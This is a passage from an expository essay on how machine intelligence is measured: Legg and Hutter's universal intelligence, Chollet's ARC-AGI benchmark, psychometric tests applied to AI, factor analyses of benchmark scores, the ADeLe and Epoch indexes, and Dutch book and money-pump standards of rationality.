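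- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward people for preferring simple explanations.

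Suppose there were only two environments, both games in which the agent presses one of two buttons each turn. In the repeating game, it earns a reward whenever it presses the same button as on the previous turn, and in the alternating game, whenever it switches. The first chance to earn is worth 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, so no agent can earn more than 1 in total. If the shortest program for the repeating game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the alternating game is 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

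An agent that tries repeating first, and changes if it earns nothing, collects the full reward in the repeating game. In the alternating game it misses only the first 1/2. Its score is:

1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 1/2 ≈ 0.141

| Agent | Reward in repeating game | Reward in alternating game | Score | Score if the program lengths are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Always alternates | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
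| Tries repeating first, then adapts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| Tries alternating first, then adapts | 0.5 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

The best agent in the fourth column can learn and expects the simpler game. An agent that can learn but expects the more complicated game scores 0.094, which is worse than an agent that only repeats.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

No one can calculate the universal intelligence of a real system, partly because the measure covers infinitely many environments. The calculation also requires each environment's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A researcher can find a short program but often cannot prove that it is the shortest, because some shorter programs may run for an extremely long time and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish.

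Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments they describe, and giving shorter programs more weight. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was "not straightforward". Hernández-Orallo's older C-Test avoids the difficulty by using a measure of complexity that can be calculated because it also counts a program's running time. The test consists of letter sequences such as "a, d, g, j" (the next letter is m) and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (the next is g). Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, report that people's results on it were reasonable, but object that the test-taker only predicts and never acts.

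The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer for which the programs are written. A task that needs one line of code in one programming language may need a page in another. Changing the machine can add at most a fixed number of bits to any program, but a few bits can change a ranking. In the last column of the table, the alternating game has the shorter program, and the two agents that adapt have swapped ranks.

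Legg and Hutter knew that an agent's score depends on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the problem is severe if the choice of machine is unrestricted. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action decides whether it gets the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. A suitably chosen machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Any program, including one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some reference machine.

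Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one for a real test. But researchers have not agreed on what makes a machine natural, and Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 and failed. Until someone succeeds, two evaluators could choose different reasonable machines and disagree about which of two similar systems is more intelligent.

The weights cause another problem even when everyone agrees on the machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Running a hospital would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so doing it perfectly would add almost nothing to a system's score. As a partial remedy, Legg and Hutter suggest measuring the length of programs that can draw on background knowledge such as Wikipedia. Environments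 that resemble the human world would then need shorter programs and count for more. The choice of background knowledge would still affect the ranking.

### How universal intelligence relates to rationality

Universal intelligence depends only on how much reward an agent can expect to obtain, regardless of how it reasons or whether it reasons at all. But Legg and Hutter try to exclude luck. Suppose someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks a player "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes. By the thirteenth note, the player will have learned to say yes every time, but this time the questioner will shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. *Universal Intelligence* treats "yes" as the more intelligent answer because it was most likely to succeed given what the first player knew.

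Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a standard of instrumental rationality (choosing well given one's beliefs), in which the environment's rewards set the goals. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly interprets their formula as a single number for performance in decision making, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

The score also depends on whether an agent's initial beliefs match the evaluator's. AIXI, a theoretical agent that initially weights each environment as the formula does and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward, gets the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built for a different reference machine can score close to the minimum, even though it chooses perfectly by its own beliefs. An evaluator who wanted to test only instrumental rationality would have to judge each agent's choices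 by that agent's own beliefs.

Legg and Hutter also leave computational efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, though they accept that it matters to engineers. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. Russell's proposal, bounded optimality, instead judges a program against what its hardware and available time allow.

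### Chollet's objection to measuring skill

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that high skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and can probably learn many other things. A chess program may have no such ability. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its engineers had supplied most of the understanding, and the program could only play chess.

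Developers can also increase a system's skill by adding training data. Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough stored examples, this program could master any game, but it would learn nothing that helped with a different one. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could similarly come close to the maximum score on Legg and Hutter's measure by looking up what AIXI would do in each situation during the early steps, because later rewards contribute so little.

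OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, is Chollet's main recent example. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task in a chosen range, his formula compares how far the system had to go beyond what it already knew with how much built-in knowledge and experience it used. If two programs have the same built-in knowledge and reach the same level of skill, one after five examples and the other after five million, the first is more intelligent.

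Chollet also rejects the idea of a universal test, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked them to find the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet therefore wants tests to cover the range of tasks people can do, and he accepts that any such range reflects human interests.

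### ARC-AGI and the effect of the harness

Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI), consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids in which the same unstated rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with or acquire very early, such as counting and recognising objects.

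The benchmark counts correct answers rather than calculating Chollet's formula. Each puzzle gives only a few examples and requires only basic knowledge. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, so the organisers keep some of theirs secret. Secrecy helps prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but it is less effective against practice on the general type of puzzle.

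AI models have nearly mastered the original version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on it. The same model scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer version that puts the system in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of these games. The best AI model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the games in March 2026.

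In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second one. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The second harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models because the standard harness is the same for every company.

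Both scores are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. The higher score may better indicate what the whole system can do, since a company that buys Astra will use it with memory tools. The lower score is fairer for comparing models. On Chollet's view, it also matters whether OpenAI's features would help with any long task or mainly with games like these. If they would help with any long task, the extra 37 points reflect a more capable system. If OpenAI had adapted them to the benchmark, some of those points would reflect its engineers' understanding of the games.

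### Giving machines human intelligence tests

Researchers have tried human intelligence tests on machines since the 1960s, when Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy problems. In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed the research programme Psychometric AI. They counted an agent as intelligent only if it "excels at all established, validated tests" of human intelligence. They later added tests of creativity and mechanical ability.

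Legg and Hutter objected that these tests assume anyone who can complete number series, verbal analogies and shape patterns has learned to do other things too. This is true of people but may be false of computers. A programmer can write a separate routine for each type of question and get a respectable IQ score from a program that is useless for anything else. Chollet made the same complaint about ANALOGY, because Evans had worked out how to solve the problems and the program only carried out his method.

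This objection is weaker for today's language models, which aren't programmed to answer specific questions and can do much more than IQ tests, so researchers have returned to human tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, each weighted 10%. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

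| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

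The questions are often easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did worst at storing new memories, which includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later without a reminder. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at retrieving memories, which includes avoiding hallucination (stating false information as fact). GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

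A system's scores on the separate abilities are more informative than its total score. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but a system could then score 90% without being able to form any lasting memories, which would be severely disabling in a person. Hernández-Orallo lists worst-case performance as an alternative to the average, and on that measure GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero. The average suits a user who will give the system many separate jobs, while the worst case is a better guide for an employer filling a job that requires all ten abilities.

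The choice of abilities is also open to question. Speed makes up a tenth of the score because it is a recognised human ability, but a faster language model is not necessarily more intelligent.

### Whether human tests are valid for machines

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. An IQ test will produce a score for a language model whether or not the model has the trait that the test measures in people, just as a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm might show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

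Test designers choose questions and interpret scores by studying how a particular group of people answers. Those results need not apply to another group. Sühr and colleagues express this with a simple equation for each question:

score = α + λ × trait + error

Here α is the expected score of someone whose trait level is zero, and λ, the question's loading, is how strongly the score depends on the trait. A test has measurement invariance between two groups if members with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each score. Suppose one extra unit of reasoning ability raises a person's expected score on a puzzle by 0.7 points but a model's by only 0.1, because models mostly solve it from memory. A person and a model could then get the same score even if their reasoning abilities were very different.

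Similar average scores for models and people do not show that a test works on models. On a personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, a model might answer 4 to everything. The scorer reverses items such as "I am quiet", so the model would get 4 for "I am talkative" but 2 for "I am quiet", an average of 3. Human averages in one large sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score would look like a normal person's. Earlier work by Sühr and colleagues found models trained to follow instructions answering in this way.

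Benchmarks written for machines have related problems. A model's training data may include the test questions, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Sühr and colleagues also cite evidence that changing the order of the answer options can lower a model's accuracy on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Other researchers found that models do better when the correct answer is a common phrase. Neither factor would have much effect on a person who understands the material. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 on chemistry, so law counts nearly six times as much in a simple average. A developer could therefore raise a model's supposed general intelligence by training it on law.

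People may also trust a model too much after it passes a professional exam. Sühr and colleagues mention research that tested language models on the bar exam, and a Wyoming judge who sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The incident shows that a model can lack an ability most people would take for granted in anyone who had passed the bar, though it does not show that the exam results misled those lawyers.

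Defenders of benchmarks reply that a test can be useful without measuring a human trait. Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks rank models reliably, which is enough to guide progress. The best evidence comes from a 2019 study by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the test sets of two popular image-recognition benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed considerably, but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this as a case for rankings, but answer that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so the result does not support comparisons between models and people.

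Hendrycks and colleagues can give a different defence. Their definition is based on whether a system can do what a well-educated adult can do, and testing each task directly can show this even if the system does the task in an entirely different way. They also specify types of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can write new ones that no model has seen, which addresses much of the worry about contamination. But they describe the tasks as tests of underlying abilities, and that further claim needs evidence of measurement invariance. Without it, a model that passes every listed test of planning may still plan badly in situations the tests do not cover.

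Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop new constructs for AI and tests to measure them. Machines offer some advantages, because an experimenter can give the same model a question many times with small changes, or control what it learned beforehand. But researchers would also need a representative sample of models, and nobody has settled what would count as one. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals.

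## Whether AI models have a general factor

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and several studies have found a general factor among models that is stronger than g, the general factor found among people. Researchers disagree about what this factor means. Newer and larger models are better at almost everything, and that alone could make benchmark scores correlate.

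### From people to models

Researchers look for a general factor among AI models by substituting models for people and benchmarks for tests. They correlate each pair of benchmarks across models, then run a factor analysis on the correlations. If the models that do best in mathematics also tend to do best in law and reading, the first factor will be large.

Like g, a general factor among AI models describes differences within a group, so it does not measure how capable any single model is. If ten models all scored 95% on every benchmark, they would be very capable but would have no general factor, because their scores would not differ. Ten models with low scores could have a strong general factor if the ones that did better at mathematics also did better at everything else.

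Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, similarly point out that many computer scientists use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a level of ability, usually the human level. Psychologists find a general factor, g, among people at every level of ability, so even weak models could have general intelligence in their sense. A general factor is therefore not evidence that a model is close to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

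### What the factor analyses found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting text). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a general factor could underlie all three. Burnell and colleagues' factor model also fitted the scores poorly, as they had expected with so few language models, and later studies used much larger samples.

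For their published analysis, Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores in March 2024 from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The leaderboard listed 3,862 models, and the researchers removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations among the 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests given to people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

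Ilić and Gignac had expected the tests to form four groups from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. But the statistical model with those groups produced negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations suggest why it failed. They had classed HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, as a reasoning test. It correlated at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading, but only 0.45 with elementary mathematics problems they had also classed as reasoning.

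Across language models, scores on the test of law, business ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on the test of health knowledge. A person who knows a lot of law may know little medicine, because each takes years to learn, but a language model usually trains on text about both. The statistical model that finally fitted the scores had a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading combined.

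The factor may look stronger than g partly because of the tests. Benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of questions, which makes the scores very reliable and the correlations stronger. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than for people. The battery was also narrow, with no spatial tests. Ilić and Gignac had removed some questions on which higher-scoring models did no better than lower-scoring ones, which would make the remaining scores more consistent.

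More recent benchmarks give a similar result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. They concluded that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing.

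| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66% of the variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest of five factors, with 72% of the variance that the factors explain |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First principal component with 90% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Single factor with 75% of the variance |

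The percentages are not directly comparable. Krakauer's is for a principal component, which includes some variance that the tests do not share. Kearns's is a percentage of only the variance that his five factors explain, so the same factor's share of the total variance would be smaller.

### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai had earlier defined artificial intelligence as a system's maximum capacity to complete new tasks. By that definition, a model that answers questions much like those in its training data shows achievement rather than intelligence, as a student does when tested on a chapter they have revised.

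Factor analysis cannot show whether a general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, because both produce positive correlations. Spearman's correlations between classics, French and mathematics, for example, came from children's positions in class, a measure of achievement. To separate the two, researchers need tasks that the models could not have practised.

Haznitrama and colleagues tried something close to this with three tests that psychologists use on people. The first was Raven's matrices. In the second, the model had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it had already ruled out. In the third, it had to infer an unstated rule for matching cards and detect when the rule changed. Across ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks.

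That supports a broad general factor, but scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With so few models, the true correlation could be moderately negative or strongly positive. Still, the models generally did worse with pictures than with text, while people found the text version of the matrices harder. A battery of mostly text tests could therefore make models' abilities look more uniform than they are.

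### Models that improve together

Unlike the people who take an intelligence test, AI models are often improved versions of those tested the year before, and this alone can produce a general factor.

Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of two parts. The first is a time trend, which is the same for both benchmarks and rises with the model's release date. Across all the models it has a variance of 4. The second is noise with a variance of 1, independent for each benchmark. Each score then has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, and the two scores share only the trend, so their covariance is 4. The correlation is:

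4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.8

Among models released on the same date, the trend is identical and only the noise differs, so the correlation is zero. Knowing that a model beats its contemporaries on one benchmark would not help predict whether it beats them on the other. But a researcher who ignored release dates would find a first principal component that explains (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% of the variance.

Krakauer also got 90%, from 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. To check how much of this was due to time, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. The lines accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores.

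The remaining differences still correlated positively for every pair of benchmarks, at 0.71 on average, and the first component accounted for 77% of the variance. If the time trend had explained everything, that share should have been far smaller. When Krakauer shuffled the original scores, the first component's share exceeded about 41% in only one case in twenty. Models that beat their contemporaries on one benchmark therefore tended to beat them on the others.

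A straight line is a crude correction because AI progress speeds up and slows down, so some of the shared trend may remain after the correction. Models released in the same month also differ in cost and size. When a company releases a large model and a cheap small one together, the large one will usually be better at everything.

### Is the factor just model size?

Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for size, which he measures by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. His data came from a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard and covered 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or identifying the shape that drawing code produces.

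In his simplest analysis, one factor dominated, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on it, even though he had not used size to derive the factor. When he removed the part of each task's scores that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

These results show that model size matters a great deal, but the factor is more than a proxy for size. Parameter counts explained less than half of the variation in the factor. The correlation of 0.48 that remained after the correction is also about as strong as what psychologists find among tests given to people.

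For his second argument, Kearns built a model of the scores that adjusts for size and lets performance follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. He then found three factors in place of the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. He concluded that the general factor was an illusion caused by size.

But he also ran a version with the S-shaped curve and without size, and its main factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no further difference. His factors can also correlate with one another, so there could still be a general factor above them. When he used his full model to predict scores on held-out tasks, its average error was lower than that of a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

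Even if model size fully explained the general factor, the factor would still be real. If better childhood nutrition improved all of people's mental abilities, the improvement would be general even though we knew its cause. Kearns's results do, however, undermine the use of a single benchmark as evidence of a specific ability. If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with history questions as with other mathematics benchmarks, the scores give no reason to think it measures mathematical ability in particular.

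### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer claims that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
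| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that in the second period every company followed the same approach of larger models and more data, so all abilities improved together. Later models differed more in design, and some worked through a problem at length before answering. With all 22 models pooled, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variance. Krakauer thinks the large differences between early and late models hide the recent decline.

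The last group has only four models, too few to support the claim. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, so that any correlation was accidental, the first component explained at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. With four models, this would happen more often. He accepts that the two-factor pattern he sees in the last group is only descriptive.

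He relies more on a fall from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, measured on five benchmarks with seven models in each period. He attributes the fall to real differences in design. But models' average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and scores bunch together as models approach the top of a benchmark, so noise makes up more of the remaining differences.

In the earlier example, four benchmarks with a shared variance of 4 and noise variance of 1 would correlate at 0.8, and the first component would account for 85% of the variance. If the models became more alike, so that the shared variance fell to 1 while the noise stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.5 and the component's share to 62.5%, even though the models had not specialised at all. To tell whether a weaker factor comes from specialisation or from models becoming more alike, researchers would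 need harder benchmarks on which recent models still differ widely.

The negative correlations that Krakauer takes as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another could appear without any such trade-off. He removed the first component from the scores and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But a model can't be better than its own overall level at everything, so some negative correlations are expected. When five benchmarks count about equally towards the component and the leftover scores are similarly spread out, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25.

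The few positive correlations that remained suggest two groups of abilities below the general factor. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics correlated with programming (0.53). However, 19 models are too few to be confident about these groups.

He also reports a "Great Rotation", in which adding one model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees. He treats this as a change in what general intelligence means for models. The angle is the largest he found, but its cosine is 0.994, so the component's weights on the five benchmarks barely changed.

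### Which models count

Factor analyses of models also lack a representative sample. Companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and they train with popular benchmarks in mind. Three months after Ilić and Gignac downloaded their data, 264 of the models they had kept at that stage were no longer on the site.

Variants of the same original model are a particular problem. If a leaderboard had 300 versions of one strong model and 300 of one weak model, nearly every pair of benchmarks would correlate strongly across the 600 entries, even though there would really be only two models to compare. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so removing more near-duplicates did not change their findings. However, the filter for their smallest sample compared names and sizes, so it would miss versions of the same original that had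 different names.

AI models also share designs and training text. Features identical in every model cannot explain why some score higher than others, but differences in the amount or quality of training text can. More text raises a model's scores in both law and medicine, even if the model uses separate knowledge for each. Thomson's sampling model, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small elements, therefore remains a possible explanation for the correlations in AI models' scores, as it does for people's.

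### Rating tasks instead of comparing models

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed ADeLe (annotated demand levels) as an alternative to factor analysis in a 2026 *Nature* paper. They object to factor analysis because its results depend on which models and benchmarks are in the sample. Adding new models can change the factors and an old model's scores on them. Researchers also have to decide afterwards what each factor means.

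ADeLe starts by rating what tasks demand. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one kind of demand from 0 upwards. The demands include attention, logical reasoning, understanding other people's minds, and several areas of knowledge. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and the researchers compared the ratings with the answers of 15 language models. A model's ability on each rubric is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

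For example, a question about drug interactions might need level 4 knowledge of science and level 2 reasoning. A model with abilities of 3 in science and 5 in reasoning would probably fail it, while a model with 5 in science and 3 in reasoning would probably succeed, even though the two might have the same benchmark average. An evaluator could make these predictions without comparing either model to any other, because the scales were fixed in advance.

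Zhou and colleagues tested such predictions by training a separate program to forecast, from a question's 18 ratings, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Its forecasts were better than those of programs that worked directly from the question's text, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft Research, which took part in the project, reported that the forecasts were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is hard to judge without the models' own success rates, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly.

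The ratings also help show what a benchmark measures. If a test of reasoning about time also needs a lot of historical knowledge, a low score could come from weakness in either. Factor analysis can reveal that two benchmarks overlap, but it does not identify the demand they share.

People chose the method's 18 scales and wrote the levels, and a different team might have divided abilities differently. A level that seems one step harder to a person may not be one step harder for a model. The method also does not settle whether models have a general factor, because scores on the 18 abilities could correlate across models. But an evaluator may not need to know whether there is a general factor to judge whether a system can do a particular job.

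### One number from many benchmarks

By contrast, the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created it partly because benchmarks go out of date. Old models may have no results on the newest tests, and developers stop reporting results on tests that have become too easy, so a simple average would compare models on different tests.

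The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope *a* that sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch's program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the available scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has a capability of 150.

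Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a new one has a difficulty of 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 73% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. If a later model is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 73%, its capability is about 170. The two models can go on the same scale because the scores of models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder the new one is.

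This method assumes that one number per model predicts benchmark scores reasonably well, and the strong correlations among benchmarks support that. It does not require a real general ability. The correlations could come from a single ability, from model size, or from thousands of separate improvements that arrive together.

The time trend that complicates factor analysis is also less of a problem for Epoch's index, which is meant to measure models' steady improvement over the years. That improvement creates false correlations when a researcher is testing whether models share an underlying ability.

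The index is less useful for choosing between models released at the same time, because models with the same overall score can have very different strengths. A company that wants to automate reading medical scans, for example, should look at the separate results that make up the index.

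## Formal standards of rationality for an agent

A test of rationality needs a normative model rather than the answer key that most benchmarks use. A normative model is a rule, such as Bayes' theorem or expected utility, that determines what answer would be rational. Philosophers and economists have developed such rules for beliefs, preferences and purchases, and computer scientists have added one for programs with limited time and computing power. An evaluator can use some of these rules to find errors without knowing what the agent wants. Others require that knowledge, and several of the rules are disputed.

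### Beliefs and Dutch books

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. If it acts on these beliefs, it will pay a bookmaker $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. It pays $1.20 in total and collects $1 whatever the weather, so it loses $0.20.

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If the agent's two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bookmaker could still guarantee a profit by buying the tickets instead of selling them. An agent is safe from Dutch books only if its probabilities obey the axioms of probability theory. The argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he mentioned it only in passing, and scholars still disagree about what he meant to show.

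A similar argument applies to changes of mind. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.2 to dark clouds this evening and thinks that, if they appear, the chance of rain is 0.5. But when it actually sees dark clouds, it will raise that chance to 0.6. With the amounts that Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, uses for such a case, the bookmaker arranges three bets:

- The agent pays $0.02 for a ticket worth $0.10 if dark clouds appear.
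- The agent sells, for $0.50, a ticket worth $1 if it rains. If no clouds appear, the sale is off and the agent returns the money.
- If clouds do appear, the agent buys a ticket worth $1 if it rains, now for $0.60.

Without clouds, the agent loses $0.02. With clouds, it gains $0.08 on the cloud ticket but has sold a rain ticket for $0.50 and bought an identical one for $0.60, so it again loses $0.02. It could have avoided the loss by keeping to its earlier probability of 0.5 for rain given clouds.

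An agent can escape a Dutch book by refusing to bet, and a language model that gives weather forecasts never buys tickets. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, therefore rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that needs only the aim of being accurate. One measure of accuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances between an agent's probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. If it rains, the agent that gave 0.6 to both rain and no rain scores:

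(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

The agent also scores 0.52 if the weather stays dry. An agent that gave 0.5 to each would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so it would be more accurate. In 1998 Joyce proved that whenever an agent's probabilities break the axioms, some other set of probabilities is more accurate whatever happens.

### Preferences and money pumps

Jon Doyle's *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992) lists three conditions for rational preferences. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). It never prefers A to B while also liking B at least as much as A (consistency). And if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity).

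Suppose a shopping program breaks the last condition. It prefers phone A to phone B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $1 to swap a phone for one it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers it B, then A, then C, charging $1 for each swap. The program now has the phone it started with and $3 less, and the trader can begin again. Economists call this a money pump.

An agent that meets Doyle's conditions can rank its options, and we can give each option a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. These numbers show only the order. As Doyle points out, the tenth smallest person in a room need not be twice as tall as the fifth smallest.

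Choosing between gambles takes more than a ranking. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added two axioms to completeness and transitivity:

- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that offers some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

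They proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if it assigned each outcome a utility and always picked the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

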